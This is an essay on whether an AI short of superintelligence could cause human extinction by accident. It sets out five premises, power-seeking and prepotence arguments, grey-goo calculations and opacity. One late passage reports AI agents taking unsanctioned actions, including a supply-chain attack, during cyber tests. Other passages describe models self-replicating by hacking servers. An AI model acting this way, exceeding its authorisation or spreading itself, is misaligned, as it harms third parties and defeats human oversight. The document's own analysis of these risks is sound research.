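# Could an automated system short of superintelligence cause human extinction by accident?

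## The claim and the five premises it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects in some other way. Most writing on the subject concerns machines that surpass people in intelligence and then work against them. A smaller group of writers holds that a machine, or many machines together, could end humanity while remaining less capable than people in many respects, even if nobody wanted that outcome. It would be enough that the machine controlled something lethal and that the people in charge could neither follow what it was doing nor stop it once the damage began.

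An automated system here means one or more machine decision-makers whose outputs take effect without a person approving each one. This includes a program that places its own orders on a stock exchange, but not one that only recommends orders to a trader. "By accident" means that no designer, operator or user intended the result. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021), a survey of the main arguments, separates accidents from misuse, where a person uses the system to cause harm, and from structural risks, where the technology makes the surrounding political or military situation more dangerous.

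### The argument from power-seeking

The better-known argument traditionally starts from a superintelligent agent. As Vold and Harris present it, someone could build a system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people might then be unable to control it. The system's goals might not fit human values, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Almost any goal also gives an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which can bring it into conflict with people.

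Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replaces superintelligence with three milder conditions. The system has advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents the effects of gaining and keeping power over people with reasonable accuracy. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. Carlsmith argues that people will have strong incentives to build systems that meet all three conditions, that safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to deploy, and that some may seek power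 on a scale that permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity by 2070. He put the chance of this at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

Carlsmith notes that none of this requires superintelligence or even general intelligence. But in his argument, unlike in the accident claim, the system gains power and holds on to it against human resistance. Nuclear contamination, he observes, is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. He argues that a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not try to keep that power when people move to stop it. That makes it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. This is a serious difficulty for the accident claim, though such a system may still be able to do a lot of harm, because people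 may already have given it a great deal of power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give the example of armed forces that hand control of drones to AI.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a broader category that also includes unrecoverable collapse and the permanent loss of human control over the future. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat these three outcomes as separate endpoints that each need their own evidence.

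Mass death can fall far short of extinction. Vold and Harris write that existing nuclear arsenals could cause unprecedented death tolls, yet experts give a relatively low probability to extinction from a nuclear war. The explosions would be unlikely to kill everyone directly, and extinction, if it came at all, would more probably follow over years from uninhabitable land and scarce resources. Societal collapse also differs from extinction. If an automated electricity network failed across a continent and took factories, payments and communications with it, the failure would show how an industrial society can break down, but little about what would happen to people who grow their own food and never depended on the network. Disempowerment need not involve any deaths. A population might stay healthy, numerous and rich while machines made every important decision and no institution could take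 the decisions back, so proof of disempowerment would not establish that anyone was going to die from it.

Sienicki and Sienicki define Q_bio as the probability that humanity avoids extinction given a hazardous process F, so the probability of extinction given F is 1 − Q_bio. They define Q_civ as the probability, also given F, that civilisation is preserved or eventually recovers. The two probabilities can differ widely, as when a process leaves civilisation a 10 per cent chance and the species a 99 per cent chance.

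Published estimates require the same caution. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10 per cent is for permanent disempowerment, whether or not it kills everyone, so it is not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent systems

A narrow system, such as a program that plays only chess or Go, excels at specific tasks but cannot apply its abilities to other problems. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the fields in which humans do. Some definitions are stricter. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) defines it as the ability to solve arbitrary solvable problems, which no human can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

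Many possible systems would be generally intelligent but not superintelligent. One example is a system that did most office work as well as an ordinary employee. Another is a system that surpassed every chemist and programmer but judged people and institutions no better than the average person. Neither would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which explicitly includes social skills and general wisdom. The phrase "short of superintelligence" covers all such systems, as well as narrow ones.

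Writers disagree about whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are narrow. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) classes them as narrow, however astonishing their imitations, because it holds that algorithms cannot set their own goals or deal with ill-defined problems. Anyone who judges by the range of tasks a system performs would hesitate to call a program narrow when it converses, writes code and scores highly on standardised tests. The accident claim covers these models whether or not they count as narrow.

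### The five premises

Parts of the argument appear separately in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, an online catalogue with entries on powerful systems that nobody understands, events that move too fast for people to respond, and accidents with powerful technologies. The catalogue also records a reply to the entry on poorly understood systems: the argument gives a reason to think the risks are unusually high, but it does not establish how large they are, so it does not show that they threaten humanity as a whole. The argument needs five premises to get from these parts to extinction. The reconstruction below is new, and none of the writers cited here has endorsed it in this form.

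1. Power premise: an automated system short of superintelligence can come to control a process with lethal effects on a global scale.
2. Opacity premise: the people responsible will not understand what the system is doing in time.
3. Accident premise: the system will set off or sustain the lethal process although nobody intended it to.
4. No-remedy premise: once the process is under way, people will be unable to stop or reverse it.
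5. Completeness premise: the process will kill everyone, including the isolated and the prepared.

The conclusion that an automated system short of superintelligence could cause human extinction by accident follows only if the premises all hold in a single scenario. A game-playing program may be opaque, a missile-control system powerful and a computer virus hard to recall, but these separate examples don't show that one system could have all three properties.

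If the power premise is false, a system can behave in ways nobody foresaw and do little harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, cites an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, was meant to design an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up the required oscillating signal from neighbouring computers. Nobody intended that, and it was harmless because the algorithm controlled only one circuit board. If the accident premise is false, either the lethal process never starts or somebody meant it to start, in which case the extinction is deliberate, even if it involves machines. If the no-remedy premise is false, people shut the system down or repair the damage, which is what Carlsmith expects them to do with a system that does not resist. If the completeness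 premise is false, some people survive, and the event is not an extinction.

In the no-remedy premise, a population counts as "unable" to stop a process if it has the means to do so but cannot agree to use them in time. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call a technology unstoppable only if humans could not halt its effects even if they all agreed to. But they add that humanity might also die out despite being able to save itself at every point along the way, and an argument about accidents has to allow for that case.

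It is less clear that the argument needs the opacity premise. People might understand exactly what a system was doing and still be unable to stop it, for instance if it had already released something that spreads by itself. Opacity would then make extinction more likely, by hiding the fault until late, but would not be necessary for it. But people have some chance of removing a fault they understand early, and perhaps no realistic accident would happen without opacity. The answer depends on what opacity amounts to in practice.

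### Three readings of "could"

The weakest reading of the conclusion is that no law of nature rules out extinction by this route. This is easy to accept, but it justifies very little, because the laws of nature also permit many disasters that nobody prepares for.

A stronger reading is that the event is plausible under known conditions, meaning that someone can describe a route to it from technologies and institutions that exist or that people have good reason to expect. Vold and Harris use this reading. They decline to assign probabilities and try to separate scenarios that deserve attention, even if extremely unlikely, from science fiction. Bales and colleagues likewise advise readers to take the arguments as aiming to show plausibility rather than very high probability or proof.

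The strongest reading of the claim is that accidental extinction is likely enough to act on, which depends on its probability, what is at stake and the cost of prevention. The probability is hard to estimate because human extinction has never happened. Critch and Krueger show that past survival supports only a weak estimate even for natural causes. Laplace's law of succession puts the chance that an event will occur in the next trial, after not occurring in n trials, at 1/(n + 2). Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of 1/102, or about 1 per cent, of extinction in the next one. They offer this only as a naive upper estimate. Automated systems with any serious power have existed only for decades, so their record constrains the estimate far less.

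The structure of the argument offers some help. If P stands for probability over a fixed period, then

P(extinction by accident) = P(power) × P(accident | power) × P(no remedy | power and accident) × P(completeness | power, accident and no remedy).

Opacity raises the chance of an accident and lowers the chance of a remedy, so it is already reflected in the other factors and is not counted separately. As an illustration, if each of the four factors were one in ten, their product would be 1 in 10,000; if each were one in two, it would be 1 in 16. Showing that any one factor is very small is enough to reject the strongest reading, and the completeness premise is the natural one to challenge.

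Sceptics already reject that reading for the better-known argument, which concerns a superintelligence that goes rogue. Noema's magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* rates extinction from such a system as extremely unlikely, citing the physical limits it would have to overcome and the many points at which researchers could reduce the danger. A less capable system would face fewer of those limits if people had given it control of something lethal, although its route to killing everyone might be no easier.

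### Who has held the claim

Both lines of thought go back to the early years of computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene.

Critch and Krueger state the modern claim most directly. They find it conceivable that AI systems could lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. They base their argument on "prepotent" AI, which if deployed would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of humans could stop. They describe existential risk from AI as physically possible and as plausible within this century, the two weaker readings of "could", but do not try to show that it is likely. They judged the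 systems in use in 2020 too limited to pose such a risk.

Later writers took up parts of the claim. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which humanity dies out as a result of AI, but no single human or machine agency is the cause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, discuss systems already in use or close to it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) includes extremely powerful but non-general AI alongside superintelligence in its description of the conventional view. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes a stronger claim about weapons. It ranks autonomous systems on three levels, with those that can change their own goals at the highest, and considers autonomous weapons on the middle level a sufficient existential threat if no responsible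 human oversees them. This asserts the power premise but gives no argument for completeness. Sienicki and Sienicki more cautiously hold that limited systems can create difficult control problems when people deploy them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions, and they insist that every further step towards extinction needs its own support.

Philosophers sometimes frame the question in terms of algorithmic agency that its makers cannot see into or direct. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) comes closest to this vocabulary. It uses "agency" in a narrow sense that does not imply consciousness or moral standing, to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* denies that algorithms have any agency, but it still locates the danger in narrow systems and how people use them rather than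 in artificial general intelligence. Both papers leave room for harm from systems without desires, but neither amounts to a case that such systems could cause human extinction.

The majority view remains closer to the power-seeking argument. In a critical review of the debate, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe existential-risk positions as centred on power-seeking intelligences that seize control of infrastructure or humanity. Even when the extinction is accidental, the machine is usually superior to humans. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), AI wipes people out while pursuing some other objective, and humanity is helpless because the system is superintelligent. Cohen and colleagues argue that something smarter than people in every domain and indifferent to them would threaten them as people threaten other species, but that narrow intelligence presents no such danger. *Smart Enough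 to Go Extinct?* (2026) attributes the danger to general intelligence itself, so even a well-aligned superintelligence might be hazardous. However, the mechanism it describes is an ability to change the environment that exceeds the ability to predict the results, and it is not obvious that a system needs general intelligence for that.

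## Whether a system needs general intelligence to overpower humanity

An automated system could come to control a lethal process because people gave it control or because it had an ability that people could not match. The first route requires hardly any intelligence, since a government can connect a simple program to a dangerous weapon. The second is harder to judge for a system short of superintelligence.

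### What makes an AI system prepotent

Critch and Krueger approach the question through their concept of prepotent AI. On their definition, an AI system or technology is prepotent, relative to humanity, if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets both of these conditions:

- *At least as impactful as humanity*: the effects would be at least as significant as humanity's own transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
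- *Unstoppable to humanity*: no group of humans alive at the time would be able to reverse or stop the transformation, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. Merely changing the form it takes does not count as stopping it.

A prepotent system need not kill anyone. Machines that irreversibly reorganised the world's land, farms and factories but kept everyone fed could also be prepotent. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "unsurvivable" if it would create conditions in which the human species could not live. They expect an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system to be unsurvivable, because human bodies tolerate only a narrow range of conditions.

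The definition also covers a system that becomes prepotent after people start using it. In that case, nobody would have decided to release a prepotent system. Critch and Krueger list failing to recognise prepotence before deployment as one of the errors that could lead to catastrophe.

Prepotence is more than the power premise requires, because it also includes a version of the no-remedy premise. A program able to launch every missile in the world would satisfy the power premise, since it would control a lethal process, even if an engineer could disconnect it the day before a launch. Doubts about whether prepotent AI is possible therefore do not refute the power premise, although a prepotent system would largely satisfy both premises.

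### Three capabilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger look for smaller sets of abilities that could threaten humanity, rather than starting from superintelligence. Their three examples are technological autonomy, social acumen and replication speed. They avoid starting from superintelligence because Bostrom's definition covers skills that a dangerous system might not need, and because his argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to them to assume that AI behaves roughly like a rational agent.

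A technologically autonomous system could outperform the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined in original research and engineering. It might build prepotent systems if the process that set its priorities directed it to. It might also become prepotent itself by expanding its physical operations until people could resist them no better than animals can resist human industry.

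A system probably could not have this ability without general intelligence. Research on that scale involves choosing problems, designing instruments, organising production and working out why experiments failed, across many branches of science. A large collection of specialised programs might conceivably manage it together, and Critch and Krueger's definition of an AI system includes collections, but the collection would then have general intelligence in the sense used here, because it would solve problems across most of the fields in which people do. Such a system could still fall short of superintelligence if, for example, it had poor social skills, so it is a possible instance of the power premise, though a very demanding one.

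Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, whether suddenly or gradually. To show that this is possible in principle, Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust, which they trace in large part to the words of one person at a time of geopolitical unrest. The example shows that influential language can contribute to mass killing without superhuman intelligence, but it does not show that a narrow system could have the same influence, because that person had ordinary human general intelligence and a state that carried out what he said.

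There is some evidence that persuasiveness can develop separately from other abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured how far conversations with language models shifted people's views on political issues. It reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that larger models were more persuasive, but that training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than size. Some smaller models trained this way rivalled larger, more expensive ones. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

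Even so, changing a stranger's opinion in a conversation is much easier than inducing a government to give up its resources. That would presumably require an understanding of institutions, rivalries and timing, and the system would have to keep many suspicious parties cooperating at once. A narrow system seems unlikely to manage this. People might hand over their resources without being manipulated, but then the system's power would not come from its social skill.

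Fast replication is the best candidate for an ability that does not depend on general intelligence. Critch and Krueger describe AI systems that copy themselves and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for humanity to intervene. Simple organisms copy themselves without any intelligence, and some of them are very dangerous.

### Viruses and plants

Critch and Krueger support this third example with an analogy. A virus can take apart the cells of a large organism to get material for more copies of itself, and the organism may die as a side effect. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only has to solve what they call "a domain-specific problem", which is to overwhelm or get around the host's immune system. In the analogy, human civilisation is the host, the Earth's resources are its cells, and people's ability to detect and stop the machines is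 its immune system.

The virus analogy shows that one thing can destroy another without being cleverer, but it is weaker evidence that a machine could destroy humanity. Viruses have evolved against their hosts over vast numbers of generations, and natural selection has favoured the variants that evade immune defences. A newly built machine would have no such history with the defences people might use against it. Its designers could train it against some of those defences, but they would be very unlikely to do so by accident.

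Viruses also kill individual hosts far more often than they wipe out a host species. Some individuals resist infection, others live out of reach, and a virus that kills most of its hosts leaves fewer to carry it. If the host in the analogy is a civilisation, its death corresponds more closely to collapse than to extinction, because people can outlive the institutions and industries on which a civilisation depends.

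An immune system can adapt, but people can also cut off the electricity, quarantine a continent or design a new weapon. A machine that had solved one narrow problem might therefore face a different one the next day. It would have to finish before people changed their response, or adapt to whatever they tried. Adapting that broadly begins to look like general intelligence, so a narrow system would have to rely mainly on speed.

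In their Noema essay, Blake Richards and his co-authors dispute the claim that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones to extinction. They cite the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

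Richards and his co-authors use the example to argue against fears of superintelligence, but it supports the claim that a system could cause extinction by accident. The harm was a side effect of plants' growth, as plants had not evolved to attack the species that died out. Because whole species died out, the example is also a closer parallel to human extinction than the death of a single host.

But the plants acted over geological time, and none of their victims could work out what was happening and respond. Plants also live on sunlight, air and soil, whereas AI systems need people to supply them with energy, chips and maintenance. Richards and his co-authors identify three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, partly because it cannot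 maintain itself without human inputs.

They add that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this dependence and try to preserve humanity. A more limited system might not, and could kill the people it depends on, as a virus can kill the host it needs. Dependence would still limit the damage if the machines ran down once enough of their human suppliers had died, but this would prevent extinction only if some people were still alive by then.

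### Machines that consume living matter

The clearest case of lethal power without intelligence is a physical machine that makes copies of itself from the living things around it. In *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book about building things molecule by molecule, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that would spread like pollen, multiply quickly and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. A laboratory accident might be enough to start this scenario, which became known as "grey goo".

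In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) made what he called a first attempt to quantify the risk. He estimated that the simplest machine able to digest all kinds of living matter would need about 70 million atoms, including those in its two molecular arms and simple onboard computer. It would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. The fastest-growing bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to do so and can digest only certain kinds of matter.

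If nothing else limited the machines, their total mass after time t would be

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the replication time. Living things contain about 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, and the machines would have used it all when t reached about 76 times τ. With a replication time of 100 seconds, that is 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

Several physical limits make this figure unrealistic. One is travel time. Carried by the wind at 10 metres per second, the machines would take about 30 days to cover the Earth from a single starting point. They could do it in 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced points, a method Freitas compares to aircraft scattering leaflets in wartime. An accident would be much more likely to begin in one place, so the longer time is the relevant one.

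Raw materials could also run short. The machines Freitas considers contain far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make replication up to 41 times slower. A better choice of materials might ease shortages of some other elements. Freitas estimates that the machines would need to consume roughly 0.4 to 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year to outpace natural regrowth.

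The tightest limit is heat. Building each kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules with the kinds of design that Freitas could foresee. The Earth can lose extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more of it into space. Freitas calculates the shortest possible time for the final doubling of the machines' mass as

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷),

where t is in seconds, E is the heat in joules released during that doubling and T is the average surface temperature in kelvin. The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates each second, and the second is what it receives from the Sun. A smaller t requires a larger T, so faster machines make the planet hotter.

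Freitas concludes that machines would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection. At an average surface temperature of 100°C, the last doubling could take about 12 days, but water would boil and the machines could no longer use much of the chemistry they relied on. If the average temperature could rise only to 27°C, heat would begin to slow them after they had converted about 0.001 per cent of living matter, with some 17 doublings and seven months still to go.

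These results concern how much time people would have to notice the machines, which helps only if someone can act on the warning. The heat alone would not protect people, since they could not survive at 100°C. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later work on such systems, concludes from Freitas's analysis that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would require significant effort to develop and deploy. The time limit depends on the 100-megajoule figure. If builders could reduce the waste heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling might take only about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that produced so little heat.

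The analysis also suggests that machines that are easier to build would destroy less. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple machines that consumed one uniform material, such as the asphalt in roads or the rubber in tyres. The world's road asphalt weighs only about 0.6 per cent as much as its living matter, and people could survive the disaster of losing it. A machine that could digest every kind of organism would be much harder to make. Freitas considered it highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, and expected it to require long and deliberate effort or experiments aimed at creating artificial life. Once somebody had done that work, the machine could still be released by accident.

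Drexler later played down the danger. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not require self-replicating machines. This removed the main commercial reason for building a machine that might escape. Drexler said that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, but that nobody could build one with the tools then available and that development plans did not include them. Grey goo still illustrates how a system with very little intelligence could in principle have the power to kill everyone, but the power premise needs better support if it is read as a claim about plausible technology.

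### Programs that copy themselves

Software is much easier to copy than machinery. Worms spread between computers long before language models existed. The question with AI is whether a model could acquire computers, install itself on them and keep going without human help.

UK AISI tested whether models could replicate themselves with RepliBench, a set of tasks based on the steps this would require, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled more with installing themselves and maintaining access.

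UK AISI tested the steps of self-replication separately and used simulated versions of some outside services. A model that fails a necessary step probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that passes every step may still be unable to complete them in sequence. In late 2025 the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had seen no evidence of any trying to replicate spontaneously.

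*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that combined several of the steps. It tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each could break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of itself, along with the software it needed to run. The copy could then do the same to another server, and the experiment demonstrated a chain of three such replications. Earlier work had shown replication only where the model already had access to the target. Self-replication is therefore more than a theoretical possibility, but breaking into servers with known weaknesses is easier than spreading across the internet while people are trying to prevent it.

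The models in that experiment copied themselves exactly. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) also tested copying with mutations and two ways for a model to train its offspring. He found that small language models could replicate and evolve, and that natural selection improved them and adapted them to narrow niches. Selection also reduced their mutation rates. Unlike an organism, a language model can reduce its own rate to zero, which may limit its evolution. Replication by teaching offspring remains technically and economically infeasible for large models, but this does not prevent a person or program from copying a large model's files directly.

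This affects the comparison with viruses. Exact copies share the same weaknesses, so a defence that works against one will often work against the rest. To get past new defences, copies would have to evolve or work out a solution themselves. A capable language model could work one out, but it would be using broad abilities that a narrow system lacks.

Copying a program is also very different from consuming the Earth's resources. A program that spreads takes over computers, but its copies do not kill anyone unless they control something dangerous. Critch and Krueger's replication-speed example requires a system that both copies itself and consumes physical resources at a speed people cannot match. Existing programs have some ability to copy themselves but none to consume physical resources. Grey goo, which is hypothetical, would do both.

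### Whether the software adds anything

The more plausible way for an automated system to gain lethal power is therefore to use weapons, laboratories and other things that people have already made. One objection is that the missiles it launched or the pathogen it released would do the killing, and a broken switch could have had the same effect. The system's intelligence then appears to add nothing to the danger, which seems to be an old one.

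The objection is correct about intelligence in the simplest cases. Richards and his co-authors mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which follows a program stored on tape and sets off its bombs automatically when certain conditions are met. They accept that AI could accidentally kill many people, potentially even millions, and argue that flawed systems are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones. These examples support the power premise, which sets no minimum level of intelligence. They also show that people can accept much of the premise even if they think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely.

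It does not follow that automation adds nothing to the danger. The relevant comparison is between two probabilities:

added risk = P(release with an automated system) − P(release with people in charge).

A weapon may be equally destructive whether people or an automated system control it, and still be more likely to go off in one case than the other. Automation could reduce that risk if the system made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. We can't determine whether automation raises or lowers the risk by calling the weapon the real cause of death.

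Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat a system's effective power in a particular environment as a function of its cognitive abilities, autonomy, resources, the authority people have delegated to it and its coordination with other systems. They do not propose a formula for combining these factors or assume that more of any one of them always increases the risk. Authority matters partly because a system that acts directly, instead of making recommendations, removes an opportunity for someone to review the decision.

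In other cases the software would supply part of the destructive ability itself, for example by designing a new pathogen or finding a way through the defences around an existing one. That is a much larger contribution than mistakenly opening a storage vessel, which would only release a danger that already existed. The more of the destructive ability the software supplied, the more intelligence it would need, and the less the objection would apply.

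Delegation therefore makes the power premise easy to accept for systems with little intelligence, but it weakens the larger argument, because such systems can be no more powerful than the things people connect to them. If no existing weapon or pathogen could kill everyone, putting an unintelligent program in charge of one would not change that.

### Where the leading systems stand in late 2026

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are large language models, often run as agents with software that lets them use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. They can handle a much wider range of tasks than a narrow system such as a chess program. In 2024, models were already outperforming experts with doctorates on open-ended biology questions in UK AISI's tests. By mid-2025, leading models could complete more than 40 per cent of the institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour,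 up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023.

AI models had uneven abilities in 2025. They could find the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to assemble a complete design. Some of these limits may not have lasted. UK AISI reported in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, faster than before, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of its multi-step attack simulations. The institute also found that models solved harder tasks when evaluators gave them more computing power, so a single test score can understate what a model can do.

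Later reports are more troubling. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI has since examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises software or services that others rely on. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in this kind of activity more often than the company's earlier models. These findings make it harder to dismiss current systems as passive tools. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, since a system can be good at attacking computers without being as good at other things.

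The leading systems fall somewhere between narrow and superintelligent. Whether they count as generally intelligent depends on which definition one uses. None has shown the broad superiority that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires, and none has any of Critch and Krueger's three capabilities in full. No system outperforms the world's scientists and engineers combined, and none has manipulated nations into ceding their resources. Systems have copied themselves in demonstrations, but the computers involved still depend on people for electricity, repairs and replacement parts.

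Critch and Krueger judged the AI systems of 2020 too limited, in both their capabilities and their range of uses, to pose an existential risk. Both have expanded since. UK AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools, and found that between December 2024 and July 2025 new interfaces increasingly let agents carry out transactions rather than only read and analyse data. Transferring money is far from controlling a lethal process, but people are giving these systems the authority to act without waiting for them to have general intelligence.

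## What it means for a machine to act opaquely

People who give a machine the authority to act can still supervise it if they can follow what it is doing. The opacity premise is that they will not be able to follow it in time. Opacity is separate from action. A neural network that sorts holiday photographs may be opaque even though it changes nothing outside an album, while a lift carries people by rules that any engineer could explain.

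### Secrecy, training and scale

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in algorithms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance that builds on her work, lists them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale.

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. A bank may understand its lending program and refuse to show it to customers. Another source is technical illiteracy. A program can be clear to its author but meaningless to a manager who relies on it and can't read code. Machine learning creates a harder problem because nobody writes the rules. Developers run a procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit the data. They can print out every weight and still be unable to say why the system gave a particular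 answer.

According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), even someone competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for a person to examine. The paper adds that machine-learning systems will often be opaque in principle too, because they form their own models of the patterns in their data.

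Burrell separated the kinds of opacity because they need different remedies. A court order might end secrecy, and an organisation can deal with technical illiteracy by hiring people who read code, but neither remedy would do much to make a trained neural network easier to understand.

When a system is opaque because of secrecy or technical illiteracy, somebody understands it and might be able to intervene. But the opacity premise concerns the people responsible for the system, who may not be the people who understand it. A commander might have the authority to shut down a system that only a contractor understands, and the contractor might be unavailable.

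### Opaque to whom, and when

A more general definition comes from the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Roughly, these are the parts someone would need to know to justify the result. The process is essentially opaque if X, given X's nature, could not know them all. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies the definition to AI, explains that this impossibility is practical and depends on how much time, money and computing power X has.

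No one person can understand all of a large scientific project, but each group working on it can understand its own part. Humphreys argues that many computer simulations, by contrast, are so fast and complex that no group of people could in practice reproduce or understand them.

Taken literally, his definition makes almost everything opaque, because one unknown element is enough. Claus Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Beisbart's definition suits the accident claim better, since supervisors usually need to know only enough about a system to notice a dangerous fault and correct it.

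Supervisors could have a log of every action an AI system had taken and still not understand what it was doing. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

Speed can make even a simple program opaque. If a program applied ten published rules a million times a second, an engineer could explain any one of its actions in an afternoon, but by then it would have taken billions more. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases Humphreys as saying that the person responsible for an opaque system cannot survey the steps between input and output in a timely manner. The post treats this ignorance as a practical trade-off between the benefit of the output and the effort of watching how the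 system produces it. An operator might therefore accept opacity because checking would take too much effort, even though it was possible.

Suppose that people need time u to understand a fault and a further time r to respond to it, and that the harm becomes irreversible at time h after the fault begins. Understanding leads to a remedy only if

u + r ≤ h.

Complexity makes u large, and speed makes h small. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of driverless vehicles, which must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents and have no time to consult a human controller. Even if an engineer could explain the decision perfectly the next morning, the explanation would come too late to help the passengers.

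### Acting without a mind

In the thin sense that the accident claim uses, an agent is anything that selects and carries out actions that affect the world, whether or not it is conscious. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* draws no sharp line between agents and other systems. It gives four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- *Underspecification*: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
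- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world without a person intervening.
- *Goal-directedness*: how far it acts as if its purpose were to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or makes predictions over a long period.

A search engine leaves someone writing a literature review to read the papers, choose the relevant ones and write up the results. A system that wrote the review given only a topic would have more agency, because the user would no longer decide which papers mattered.

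Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but according to the paper, they lack agency because they work only within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Agency also differs from malfunction. A program with no bugs may still use a method its designers never considered, because they left the method open.

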